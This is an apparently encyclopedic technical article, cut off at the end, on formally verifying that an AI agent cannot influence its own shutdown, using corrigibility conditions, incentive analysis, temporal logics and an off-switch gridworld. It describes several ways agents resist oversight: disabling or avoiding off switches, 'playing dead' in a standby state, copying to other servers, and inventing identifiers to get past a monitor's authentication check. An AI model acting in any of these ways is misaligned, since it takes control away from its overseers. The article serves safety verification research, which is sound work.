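# Formal verification that an AI agent cannot influence its own shutdown

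## What has to be proved about an agent and its off switch

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive automatic search to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to security protocols, C programs and a storm surge barrier, the last of which Katoen (2012) gives his students as an example in *Transition Systems and Linear-Time Properties*. Since the mid-2010s, AI researchers have tried to state precisely, and in a few cases to prove, the requirement that an AI agent cannot influence whether people switch it off.

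The agent is the AI system that might influence its own shutdown. The overseer is the person or system entitled to shut it down. The off switch is the whole mechanism between the overseer's request and the agent's stopping, including the button, the wiring and the software.

Most machines have a stop control, and a machine like a lathe needs no proof that it will leave the control alone. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, distinguishes AI systems by their capacity to model their own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. Many AI systems lack that capacity. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which has no knowledge that people could shut it down and no means of stopping them. Whether MuZero shuts down depends almost entirely on what people want. Thornley then imagines a system that has a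 goal to pursue, knows about its off switch and can disable it. A proof would be worth having for this kind of system, because whether it shuts down also depends on its own goals.

### The requirement in words

Informally, the agent should stop when its overseer tells it to, and it should neither prevent nor cause that instruction. The formal literature starts from a wider idea. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

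That description is too loose to prove anything about, so they cut it down to a single button and an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function *U*, a numerical score for outcomes. They asked for a *U* that meets five conditions:

1. *U* gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *U* gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. *U* gives it no incentive to press the button itself or bring about a press in some other way.
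4. *U* favours building subagents and successors only so far as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises *U*<sub>N</sub>, the programmers' ordinary and possibly flawed statement of their goals.

They knew of no function that met all five. Thornley works with a shorter version, in which the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This version leaves out the requirement to repair the button and the extension to subagents. It includes competence because a machine that does nothing would meet the other requirements.

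The ban on causing a press is meant to prevent harm by an agent that wants to be off. Soares and colleagues worried that such an agent, if it could not reach the button itself, would do deliberate damage so that its programmers would press it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) instead discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being turned off, so that a dangerously capable system would end its own operation. Conitzer warns that the system might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure that its shutdown had succeeded. Before checking an agent, a verifier therefore has to decide whether the requirement should forbid the agent from causing a press.

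The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out an engineering principle of interruptibility, which requires that human operators be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. It therefore recommends that developers build those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. This principle is broader than the shutdown problem because it includes pausing and reversal. It is also narrower in one respect, because an agent that persuades its overseer not to use a working off button has not, on a plain reading, tampered with any mechanism.

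### Can, does, and has an incentive to

The 2015 conditions concern the agent's incentives, Thornley's conditions concern what it tries to do, and the Singapore principle concerns what it can do. These claims need different proofs, and an example with one robot and one wire is enough to show how they differ.

A robot carries boxes across a warehouse and has a blade for opening them. A wire runs over the floor from a button on the wall to a transmitter, which signals a relay inside the robot to cut the robot's power.

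The robot *can* affect the switch if some action available to it would do so. Its blade can reach the wire, so the robot can affect the switch even if it never cuts the wire. If the wire ran through steel conduit, the robot could not affect the switch.

The robot's behaviour *does* affect its shutdown if the outcome depends on what it actually does. Suppose the robot drives over the switch's wire and cuts it. Pressing the switch that afternoon has no effect, though it would have worked if the robot had taken a different route. This is true whatever the robot's goals are. A robot can also be able to prevent its shutdown without doing so. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) defines safe behaviour to allow for this case, in which actions that would evade shutdown may exist provided that the agent does not select them.

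The robot has an *incentive* to affect the switch if doing so serves its goals. If its score counts boxes delivered over the whole day, a dead wire lets it deliver more. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this precisely using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let *X* be the state of the wire and *X<sub>d</sub>* the state it would have had under decision *d*. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, there is some *d* for which setting *X* to *X<sub>d</sub>*, while keeping the decision's other effects as they were, changes the expected score. A diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the score. If the score covers only boxes delivered before noon, and the overseer uses the button only in the afternoon, no arrow runs from the wire to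 the score. If the robot then severs the wire by driving over it, it affects its shutdown only as a side effect, with no incentive to do so.

Two theorems by Soares and colleagues show that incentives also depend on how many points the robot gets for shutting down. Suppose the robot expects 10 points from a day without a press, the chance of a press is 50%, and its designers award *c* points for shutting down on a press. Leaving the wire alone is worth 5 + *c*/2. Severing it uses working time worth one point but guarantees that no press gets through, so it is worth 9, and the robot gains by severing the wire whenever *c* is below 8. If *c* is too high, the robot gains by causing a press. Suppose it can raise the chance of a press to 90% by dropping boxes in front of the overseer, losing one point if no press follows. That is worth 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which is more than leaving things alone when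 *c* is above 10.25. The theorems establish that such thresholds exist for any pair of actions with the same structure. In this example, setting *c* to 10, the best score available without a press, removes both incentives.

Making the agent indifferent to shutdown does not protect the wire. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews such "indifference" methods and notes that an indifferent agent need not preserve equipment used only during shutdown. If the quickest route crosses the wire, the robot with *c* = 10 may well take it. A proof that the agent has no incentive to interfere therefore does not show that it won't interfere, whereas a proof that it cannot interfere does, at least for the actions the proof considered.

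Researchers disagree about whether to prove that an agent cannot resist shutdown or that it has no incentive to. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist but lacks the means, since a more capable agent may find a means its designers missed. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) likewise addresses the robot's incentives and leaves it able to disable the switch. A robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational, while a robot unsure of what the human wants can treat a press of the switch as information. Carey and Everitt report that such a robot may ignore instructions if the human is less rational or if the robot's initial beliefs are inaccurate. *The Law of Stop* responds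 to the same difficulties by instead recommending permissions and external layers that do not depend on the agent's cooperation.

The incentive claim is also the most contentious. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the existing theorems need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they support fears of catastrophe, and that the technical solutions greatly reduce performance. He may be right, but whether a given robot can reach the wire to its off switch is a separate question of fact.

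### Runs, safety and liveness

To turn such a question into mathematics, a verifier describes the system as a transition system. In the version that Cunha (2017), in *Model Checking*, sets out, this consists of a finite set of states, one or more initial states, a relation that gives every state at least one successor, and a labelling that lists the facts true in each state. For the robot, with the button staying down once someone has pressed it, five states will do:

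| State | Button | Wire | Robot | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (initial) | up | whole | running | A, B, C |
| B | down | whole | running | D |
| C | up | broken | running | C, E |
| D | down | whole | off | D |
| E | down | broken | running | E |

A run is one complete sequence of states that the arrows allow, such as A, A, B, D, D and so on without end. A run that stops counts as repeating its last state forever. A trace property is a requirement that each run meets or fails on its own, so it defines a set of acceptable runs. The system satisfies the property if all its runs are in that set.

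The requirement that the robot stops when told has two versions that are easily confused. One is "whenever the button is down, the robot is off at the next step", and the other is "whenever the button is down, the robot is eventually off". The run A, C, E, E, E, … violates both, but a finite record of the robot's behaviour can refute only the next-step version. The first four entries, A, C, E, E, are enough to refute it, because the button has been down for a full step and the robot is still running. Even a million entries of E would not refute the "eventually" version, because someone might later mend the wire and the robot would then go off. The table has no arrow for mending the wire, but the record alone does not show that.

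The next-step requirement is a safety property. The definition, as Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, writes it for a property *L* and infinite sequences σ and ρ, is

∀σ ∉ *L* : ∃*k* : ∀ρ : σ[1..*k*]·ρ ∉ *L*.

For every sequence that violates *L*, there is some *k* such that every continuation of its first *k* entries also violates *L*. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the companion class, liveness properties, as those that can still be satisfied after any finite beginning. "Eventually off" is a liveness property. They also proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement on single runs combines a part that a finite record could refute with a part that no finite record could refute.

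Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property again. "Off within ten steps of a press" is one, because a record of the robot still running after ten steps is enough to prove a violation. People usually want a deadline for an off switch anyway, since a robot that stops at some unspecified time could hurt someone first.

Neither requirement fully captures the original demand, because both hold on every run in which nobody presses the button, including runs in which the robot has parked in front of it. Expressing that the robot did not prevent the press requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the robot behaved differently. This takes a hyperproperty, which is a requirement on several runs at once. The claim that the robot *can* break the wire means that some run from A reaches C, which is also not a condition on each run.

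### Model checking and machine-checked proof

Model checking takes a transition system and a property, usually written in a temporal logic such as LTL or CTL, and decides automatically whether the system satisfies the property. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), the standard textbook, describes it as a systematic check of the model. For the next-step requirement, the search can start at A and collect the successors B and C, then D from B and E from C, testing each arrow along the way. The arrow from E back to E starts with the button down and ends with the robot running, so the search stops and returns the path A, C, E, E. This path is a counterexample that an engineer can use to see what went wrong.

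Enclosing the wire in conduit deletes the arrow from A to C. The search then finds only A, B and D, and every arrow among them passes, so the tool reports that the property holds. This finite check covers even infinitely long runs, because every run can visit only these three states and follow only the arrows among them. A finite check also works for "eventually off". In the table without the conduit, the checker can detect that E loops to itself and has no exit, which no logbook could have shown.

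Zimmermann's *Verification* lists insufficient memory as a third possible outcome, besides "satisfied" and "violated". Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and thirty such facts allow more than a billion combinations.

Machine-checked proof does not have this limit. A program such as Lean or Isabelle takes a definition of the system, a theorem and a proof, all written in a formal language, and checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules of the logic. It either accepts the proof or points to the step that fails. A person or another program has to supply the proof. A failed check is less informative than in model checking, because it produces an error but no counterexample, and the theorem may still be true.

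Alpern and Schneider observe that safety and liveness call for different arguments. A safety proof rests on an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds initially and that every step preserves. With the conduit in place, "the wire is whole" is an inductive invariant, because it is true at the start and no available action makes it false. The wire is therefore whole at every step of every run, and from any state with a whole wire and the button down, the rules lead to a state with the robot off. This proof still works if the robot has a counter of delivered boxes with no upper limit. The counter makes the number of states infinite, so they could never all be checked one by one, but the argument doesn't depend on the counter's value.

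A liveness proof instead needs a quantity that falls at each step but cannot fall forever. Suppose the robot has to put down the boxes it is holding, one per step, before it powers off. After someone presses the off switch, the number of boxes it holds falls at each step and cannot go below zero, so the robot eventually powers off.

These verdicts apply only to the model. In the table, a press takes effect before the robot can react to it. If the real robot can cut the wire before then, the table is missing an arrow from B to E, and checking the table will not reveal the omission. Gunter and colleagues studied how much error of this kind a result can tolerate. They use Markov decision processes, which are transition systems with probabilities on the steps and a reward for each, and they represent shutdown by a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. If every policy within ε of the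 best achievable reward reaches a safe state in fewer than *N* steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar model, every policy within ε/2 of the best does so in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average.

The theorem has an exception called "playing dead". The altered model may contain a state that closely resembles a safe one but that the agent can leave, such as a standby mode that the designers have labelled "off". An arbitrarily small change to the model can create such a state, and the guarantee then fails completely. An engineer who wants to rely on the proof would do better to look for mislabelled states than to refine the probabilities.

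### What the model has to contain

A proof first needs a model with an agent, an overseer, a switch and an environment. Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps, in which the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Carey and Everitt separate the parts more carefully, using a chain *D*<sub>1</sub> → *H* → *D*<sub>2</sub> → *S* → *U*, where *D*<sub>1</sub> is what the agent does before any request, *H* is the human's request, *D*<sub>2</sub> is the agent's decision whether to obey, *S* is the shutdown itself and *U* is the benefit to the human.

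The model describes the agent by listing its available actions, and any proof about what the agent can do is relative to that list. If the list leaves out the robot's use of its blade, "the robot cannot break the wire" comes out true only because of that omission.

Modelling the overseer is harder. In the table above, the button can be pressed at any moment, whatever the robot does. This is reasonable for testing the wire, but it leaves no way to represent the robot manipulating the overseer. If the robot might hide its broken boxes so that nobody thinks of stopping it, the model has to include what the overseer sees and how he responds.

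Separate variables for the switch (*S*) and the decision to obey (*D*<sub>2</sub>) can represent two situations that a single variable would obscure. In one, the agent is willing to stop but can't, because at *D*<sub>1</sub> it created subagents that carry on. In the other, the request cuts the power directly, so the agent's willingness doesn't matter. The environment must also include anything else that could keep the agent running, such as the copies on new servers and blocked access to the power supply that Thornley mentions.

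Treating *H* as a separate variable also lets a verifier deal with the robot parked in front of the button. A weak form of obedience requires only that the agent never stays on after a shutdown request: *P*(*S* ≠ 0, *H* = 0) = 0, where *H* = 0 means a request to shut down and *S* = 0 means that the agent has shut down. A robot that never lets anyone near the button meets this condition because no request is ever made. Carey and Everitt define obedience as *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, where "do" means that the analyst sets the request by hand in the model, whether or not it would have occurred, and checks whether the agent shuts down. The parked robot fails this test if it has also cut the button's wire but passes if the wire is intact, so ruling out obstruction of the overseer requires a separate condition.

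## A gridworld with an off switch, checked in linear-time and branching-time logic

A gridworld is a small simulated world divided into square cells, in which an agent can move to a neighbouring cell at each step. Leike, Martic and colleagues (*AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017) built several at DeepMind to test reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward. One of these gridworlds has an off switch and reduces to a five-state model that a reader can check by hand.

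### The off-switch environment

The agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal cell, and its route leads through a narrow corridor where it could collide with workers. An interruption tile in the corridor represents times when people need to switch the agent off. When the agent steps on it, the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck there until the episode ends. A button away from the direct route disables the interruption.

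The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point at every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same grid to test language-model agents, the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour over the button takes 12. An uninterrupted agent therefore scores 42 on the direct route and 38 with the detour. An interrupted agent keeps losing points until it reaches −100, so the direct route averages −29. An agent that maximises reward should therefore press the button, even if the chance of interruption were only 3%.

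Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, so they also graded the agents on a hidden score that counts only the reward from episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores 4 points higher on this measure. They trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each of 20 runs and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow learned to ignore the interruptions, as earlier theoretical work had predicted. Rainbow is an off-policy algorithm, so it estimates how well the best actions would do even while something else is steering the agent, and an interruption does not lower its estimate of the corridor's value. An interruption replaces the agent's chosen move with another one, and Rainbow's result depended on the code making it learn from the move that the agent actually made.

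These experiments show what two algorithms did in a limited number of runs. Leike and colleagues noted that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove there is none, and recommended formal verification as a complement.

### Five states

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) describes a reimplementation of the environment in which a single number encodes both the agent's position and the state of the button. Taking this idea further gives a transition system with five states:

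| State | Running? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| start (initial) | yes | tile, disabled |
| tile | yes | off, goal |
| disabled | yes | goal |
| off | no | off |
| goal | no | goal |

At the start, the agent chooses between walking straight to the interruption tile and pressing the button. On the tile, it randomly either switches off or continues to the goal. "Disabled" covers the agent's whole walk to the goal after it presses the button. "Off" means the agent is stuck. The 2021 version puts interrupted agents in a separate cell, where every further step is also an interruption. This makes the next step depend only on the current state, which a transition system also requires.

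The goal does not count as running because the episode ends there. A real robot that stayed powered after its delivery would still be running at the goal, and its model would need an arrow from goal to off. The five states also leave out aimless wandering, which the grid allows. This omission makes no difference to the first few formulas but affects the probabilities.

### What must hold on every run

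Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes single runs. Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in 1977. Its formulas combine basic facts such as "off" with the usual connectives (¬ for "not", → for "implies") and with operators that refer to later positions in the run:

- X φ ("next") holds at a position if φ holds at the position after it.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that.
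- F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, so φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") is short for ¬F¬φ, so φ holds now and at every later position.

A transition system satisfies an LTL formula if the formula holds at the first position of every run from the initial state.

The simplest requirement for the gridworld is G ¬disabled, which means that the agent never disables the switch. The full model, which allows the agent every action, violates this safety property because it includes the run start, disabled, goal, goal, …. To check the policy that always goes straight, an engineer deletes the arrow from start to disabled. The formula then holds because "disabled" is false in all the states that remain reachable: start, tile, off and goal. Checking the formula on the full model thus shows whether the agent can disable the switch, while checking it on the model of one policy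 shows whether an agent with that policy does.

A policy is harder to model when the agent is a program with many rules. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, model-checked programs that choose their actions from explicit lists of beliefs and goals. They explored every combination of incoming information so that the result would not depend on a model of the outside world. Their proofs are about the agent's decisions, for example that it never deliberately picks an option it believes is unsafe. For the gridworld, such a proof could show that the agent never steps on the button on purpose. It would not rule out an agent with a faulty map stepping on the button by mistake, which would also disable the interruption.

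G ¬disabled is also weak because it rules out only one means of interference. If the warehouse had a second passage around the corridor, an agent could take it to avoid any risk of interruption without violating the formula. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits the gridworlds with language-model agents, describes safe behaviour in this environment as neither disabling nor avoiding the off switch. A requirement that covers both disabling and avoidance has to mention shutdown itself.

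One attempt is G(running → F off), which means that whenever the agent is running, it will later be off. The run through "disabled" violates this formula, as it should. But the run start, tile, goal, goal, … also violates it, although the agent took the direct route and was simply not interrupted. The model of the straight-ahead policy therefore fails the check. An agent passes only if every run ends in the off state, so any agent that might finish its work fails.

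Formulas of this kind suit systems in which somebody makes a request. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 temporal-logic properties for systems of cooperating AI agents. The first requires that every user request eventually receives a response. The same pattern, with "shutdown" in place of "response", would suit a robot whose overseer has pressed the button. The gridworld has no separate request, and the agent is supposed to finish if no interruption occurs. There, an interruption must remain possible for as long as the agent is running.

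### What must stay possible

Computation tree logic, or CTL, can express possibility. Its formulas hold at states, and each temporal operator comes with a letter that specifies which of the runs from that state it covers. A stands for all of them and E for at least one. The three combinations that matter most for an off switch are:

- AG φ holds at a state if φ holds there and at every state reachable from it.
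- AF φ holds if every run from the state reaches a state where φ holds.
- EF φ holds if at least one run from the state reaches a state where φ holds.

EX, AX, EG, E[φ U ψ] and A[φ U ψ] work the same way. AG ¬disabled is the same requirement as the LTL formula G ¬disabled, and EF disabled means the agent can disable the switch.

The requirement that shutdown stays possible is AG(running → EF off). To check it, a model checker first finds the states where EF off holds by working backwards from off. It includes off itself, then tile, which has an arrow to off, and then start, which has an arrow to tile. No other state has an arrow to any of these, so the search stops. The running states are start, tile and disabled. EF off is false at disabled, because the agent can only go on to the goal from there. The agent can reach disabled from start, so the model fails the requirement.

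Without the arrow from start to disabled, the only reachable running states are start and tile. EF off holds at both, so the straight-ahead policy passes, as it should, although it did not pass G(running → F off). The new formula does not mention the button, so it would also detect a one-way passage around the corridor, or any other route to a state where the agent is still running and shutdown is impossible.

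The check visits each state and arrow a limited number of times for each operator in the formula. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) states that CTL model checking takes time linear in the size of the model and of the formula, while LTL model checking takes exponential time. The exponential growth comes from the length of the formula, so it matters little for formulas as short as these.

EF off does not specify who would cause the shutdown. It is true at the start because the agent could walk into the corridor, so it is also true for an agent that wanders the warehouse forever without going near the tile. A verifier needs a logic with separate players, such as ATL, to express that an overseer can force a shutdown whatever the agent does.

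### Why LTL cannot express lasting possibility

The failure of G(running → F off) might suggest that a cleverer LTL formula would work. A short proof shows that none can.

Consider a model with two states, on and off. From on, the system may stay on or go off, and off is permanent. AG EF off holds in this model because off is reachable from both states. If some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF off, so that every model satisfied both or neither, this model would also satisfy φ. By the definition of satisfaction, φ would then hold on every run of the model, including the run on, on, on, …, in which the system never stops.

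Next, we delete the arrow from on to off. The only run from on is now on, on, on, …, and φ holds on that run, so the smaller model satisfies φ. But off is no longer reachable, so the smaller model violates AG EF off. This contradicts the assumption that the two formulas are equivalent, so no such φ exists. If "running" is true in the on state, the same proof works for AG(running → EF off).

The proof relies only on the fact that a model satisfies an LTL formula when each of its runs does, so it applies to every trace property, whatever language it is written in. Removing runs from a model can never make a trace property fail, but removing the run that leads to shutdown makes a lasting possibility of shutdown fail. Lasting possibility is therefore not a trace property, which means it is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. An agent that has run for a year without being stopped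 may have left the same log whether its off switch was working but unused or broken the whole time.

An engineer whose tool accepts only LTL can still check the requirement indirectly. EF off is true at a state exactly when G ¬off is false with that state as the initial one. She can check G ¬off from each reachable running state and accept the model only if every check fails. In the gridworld, the checks from start and tile fail, but the check from disabled succeeds because no path from that state reaches off. This method works because she has the model and can choose the initial state for each check.

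### A limit of CTL, and why it is harmless here

CTL, in turn, has no formula equivalent to the LTL formula FG off, which means that from some point on the agent stays off. The obvious candidate, AF AG off, instead means that every run reaches a state from which only off states are reachable.

An agent with a standby mode can satisfy FG off but not AF AG off. Suppose the agent is in standby, which counts as off. It may stay there forever, or it may wake up, run for one step and then shut down permanently. FG off holds because on every run the agent is eventually off for good. AF AG off is false because, on the run that stays in standby forever, at every step the agent could still wake up.

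This example rules out only one candidate formula. To rule out every CTL formula, a proof can construct, for each formula length, a pair of models such that FG off is true in one and false in the other, but all CTL formulas up to that length agree on both. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this method to show that ECTL, an extension of CTL, cannot express that in some run one fact recurs forever and another holds from some point on.

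In the gridworld the limit makes no difference, because the agent stays off once it is off. A run therefore satisfies FG off exactly when it satisfies F off, and all runs from a state satisfy F off exactly when the CTL formula AF off holds there. An engineer can check that off is permanent with the CTL formula AG(off → AG off), and then use AF off in place of FG off. If the permanence check fails, the agent can "play dead", as in the exception to Gunter and colleagues' theorem.

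### The chance of shutdown

AG(running → EF off) holds whether the switch works once in a million attempts or every time. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces A and E with probability thresholds. The formula P<sub>≥p</sub>[ψ] holds at a state if a run from that state satisfies ψ with probability at least *p*. PCTL can also set deadlines. For example, P<sub>≥0.98</sub>[F<sup>≤10</sup> off] requires a probability of at least 98% that the agent is off within ten steps.

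In the gridworld, the chance of reaching off also depends on the agent's choices. A model checker therefore computes the lowest and highest chance over all policies, and a threshold formula must hold for every policy. The calculation again works backwards. The chance is 1 at off and 0 at goal. On the tile it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and at disabled it is 0. At the start, an agent that presses the button with probability *q* ends up off with probability (1 − *q*)/2, which ranges from 0 to 0.5.

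| State | EF off | Lowest chance of off | Highest chance of off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | true | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| tile | true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| disabled | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | true | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| goal | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the highest and lowest chance can measure the agent's influence over its shutdown. At the start the gap is 0.5, so the agent's choices can change its chance of shutdown by up to 50 percentage points. If the designers removed the button, both chances would be 0.5 and the gap would be zero.

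This measure can detect interference that EF off misses. Suppose the button only reduced the chance of interruption from 50% to 1%. Off would still be reachable from every running state, so AG(running → EF off) would hold even with every action allowed. But the gap at the start would be 0.49. The measure also detects interference that makes interruption more likely. If the map contained a second button that made the interruption certain, the highest chance would rise to 1, and so would the gap.

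The gap can be zero even when the switch is unsafe. In the disabled state, it is zero because the agent has already removed any chance of shutdown and has no influence left. The engineer should therefore measure the gap at the start, before the agent has acted, and read it together with the chances of shutdown themselves.

In the full grid, unlike in the five-state model, an agent can walk in circles for 100 steps without entering the corridor, so its chance of interruption can be zero even if there is no button. Removing the button from the full grid would therefore leave the gap at 0.5. If avoiding the off switch counts as influence, that result is correct, and the design needs a change beyond removing the button. The designers could make an interruption equally likely wherever the agent goes, for example by letting it happen at a random time instead of on one tile.

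PCTL compares each probability with a fixed number. Here the intended value is known, so an engineer can require both P<sub>≥0.5</sub>[F off] and P<sub>≤0.5</sub>[F off] at the start, which together rule out any gap between the lowest and highest chance of shutdown. If she does not know the value in advance, she has to compute the two separately and subtract. Even if the overall chance stays at 50%, an agent could still influence which situations end in a shutdown, and detecting that requires comparing runs.

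### Which logics current tools use

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on large language models. Thirteen use temporal logic as their formal basis, and only one uses a probabilistic model. These counts are approximate. One reviewer selected the studies, and three raters later found 11 relevant papers that the reviewer had missed. The raters also judged three of the 13 temporal-logic papers out of scope because those papers translate English into formulas without involving an agent.

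LTL is the most common choice of logic. The survey defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, and a plan satisfies a property if its finite trace does. The definition also allows CTL and PCTL, but each state on a single trace has only one continuation, so anything possible is also certain. AG EF off then means the same as GF off, which is true on a finite trace exactly when the last state is off. Requiring that shutdown stay possible therefore amounts to requiring that every plan end with a shutdown.

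Tools based on LTL can enforce the equivalent of G ¬disabled. Agent-C, for instance, checks constraints on the order of actions while the language model is generating its next tool call, and replaces a call that would break them. The survey reports that this raised GPT-5's share of compliant behaviour from 83.7% to 100%. An engineer could use such a tool to forbid any call that edits the shutdown settings but, as in the gridworld, the rule would cover only the means of interference she thought to list.

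That weakness may be serious in practice. In one study the survey describes, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one action, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. The study used two open-weight models on one benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its figures as very low.

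Several of the LTL tools, including NL2Spec, translate requirements from English. The survey reports that 44.4% of NL2Spec's translations were accurate without help from the user and 86.11% with it. Better translation would not help with the sentence "people can always shut the agent down", because no LTL formula has that meaning. Any formula an LTL translator returned would express some other requirement, such as G(running → F off), and an engineer who trusted it would verify the wrong property.

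AgentVerify comes closest to what the gridworld needs. It treats the language model as a component that may produce any output, places it inside a finite-state machine and checks CTL formulas against the result. If the machine included an off state, this method could check AG(running → EF off) directly. The properties the survey lists for AgentVerify cover memory, tool use, skill invocation and the points at which a human must be involved, but not shutdown.

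ProbGuard is the only study in the survey with a probabilistic basis. It learns a Markov chain, a transition system with a fixed probability on every step, from recordings of an agent's behaviour, and warns when a violation becomes likely. The survey is inconsistent about how far ProbGuard uses PCTL. One appendix says it relies on the logic, and another says that none of the 38 studies applies PCTL model checking to agents' plans. In either case, a Markov chain leaves no choices open, because its probabilities already include the agent's past choices. It gives a single probability of shutdown, so the lowest and highest values are equal and the gap is always zero. Applied to recordings of A2C after training, the method would report that shutdown is unlikely but could not show that the agent's use of the button was the reason. AgentGuard, a tool outside the 38 studies, instead learns a Markov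 decision process, which keeps the agent's choices separate from chance. A checker could compute a gap from such a model, but only over the actions the agent has already tried.

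## An overseer and an agent as two players: logics of ability

The CTL formula AG(running → EF off) requires that shutdown stay possible, but it doesn't distinguish a shutdown that the overseer can force from one that needs the agent's help. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) does, by treating the system as a game in which each player chooses moves. A three-state game is enough to show the difference.

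### The three-state game

An overseer has a button wired to an agent, and the agent can cut and repair the wire. At each step both choose a move at the same time, and the two moves together determine the next state. The game starts in the state "wired".

| State | Overseer's move | Agent's move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| wired | press | leave or cut | off |
| wired | wait | leave | wired |
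| wired | wait | cut | cut |
| cut | press or wait | repair | wired |
| cut | press or wait | leave | cut |
| off | none | none | off |

The agent is running in "wired" and in "cut". If the overseer presses at the moment when the agent cuts, the press wins.

AG(running → EF off) is true in this game. From "wired", a press leads to "off" in one step. From "cut", the agent can repair the wire and the overseer can then press, so a path to "off" exists. But if the agent leaves the wire cut, the overseer can press forever without effect. The formula is true only because the agent can repair the wire, even though the switch is supposed to control the agent.

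Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, point out the same weakness in a specification for shared computer memory. Engineers had used CTL to require that a processor could always eventually read and write a memory cell. Their formula required only that all the processors together could bring this about, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". They wanted "adversarial possibility", where the processor gets access whatever the others do.

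ATL expresses adversarial possibility with the operator ⟨⟨*C*⟩⟩, where *C* is a set of players, called a coalition. A strategy σ<sub>*C*</sub> gives each player in *C* a move for every situation. Its outcomes from a state *q*, written out(*q*, σ<sub>*C*</sub>), are all the runs from *q* in which those players follow the strategy and everyone else moves in any way at all. The definition is then

*q* ⊨ ⟨⟨*C*⟩⟩γ if and only if ∃σ<sub>*C*</sub> ∀λ ∈ out(*q*, σ<sub>*C*</sub>): λ ⊨ γ.

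In words, the coalition has a strategy that makes γ true on every outcome. In ATL, γ contains a single temporal operator such as F or G, while the larger logic ATL\* also allows combinations. CTL's two path quantifiers are the extreme cases. E corresponds to the coalition of all players, who can together choose any run, and A to the empty coalition, which controls nothing.

At "wired", ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off is true, because a press leads to "off" whichever move the agent makes. At "cut" it is false, because the agent may never repair the wire, whatever strategy the overseer follows. The agent can reach "cut" while the overseer waits, so the game violates

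AG(running → ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off).

This requirement, called *standing control* in the rest of the section, means that the overseer can force a shutdown from every reachable state in which the agent is running.

A model checker finds the states where ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off holds by working backwards from "off", much as it does for EF off. It adds a state if the overseer has a move that leads into the set collected so far, whatever the agent does. It adds "wired" because the overseer can press the button there, but leaves out "cut" because the agent can stay there by leaving the wire alone. For EF off, it would add "cut" because it needs only one combination of the two players' moves that leads into the set.

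Running the wire through conduit would establish standing control by removing the agent's cutting move. Fail-safe wiring, in which a broken wire stops the agent, would also establish it, because cutting the wire would lead to "off". But fail-safe wiring lets the agent shut itself down by cutting the wire whenever the overseer could have stopped it. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F off, which is false at both running states of the original game, becomes true at "wired". The informal requirement is that the agent can neither cause nor prevent its shutdown, so a designer who chooses fail-safe wiring has to decide whether to accept the agent's ability to shut itself down.

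### A weaker formula that looks just as good

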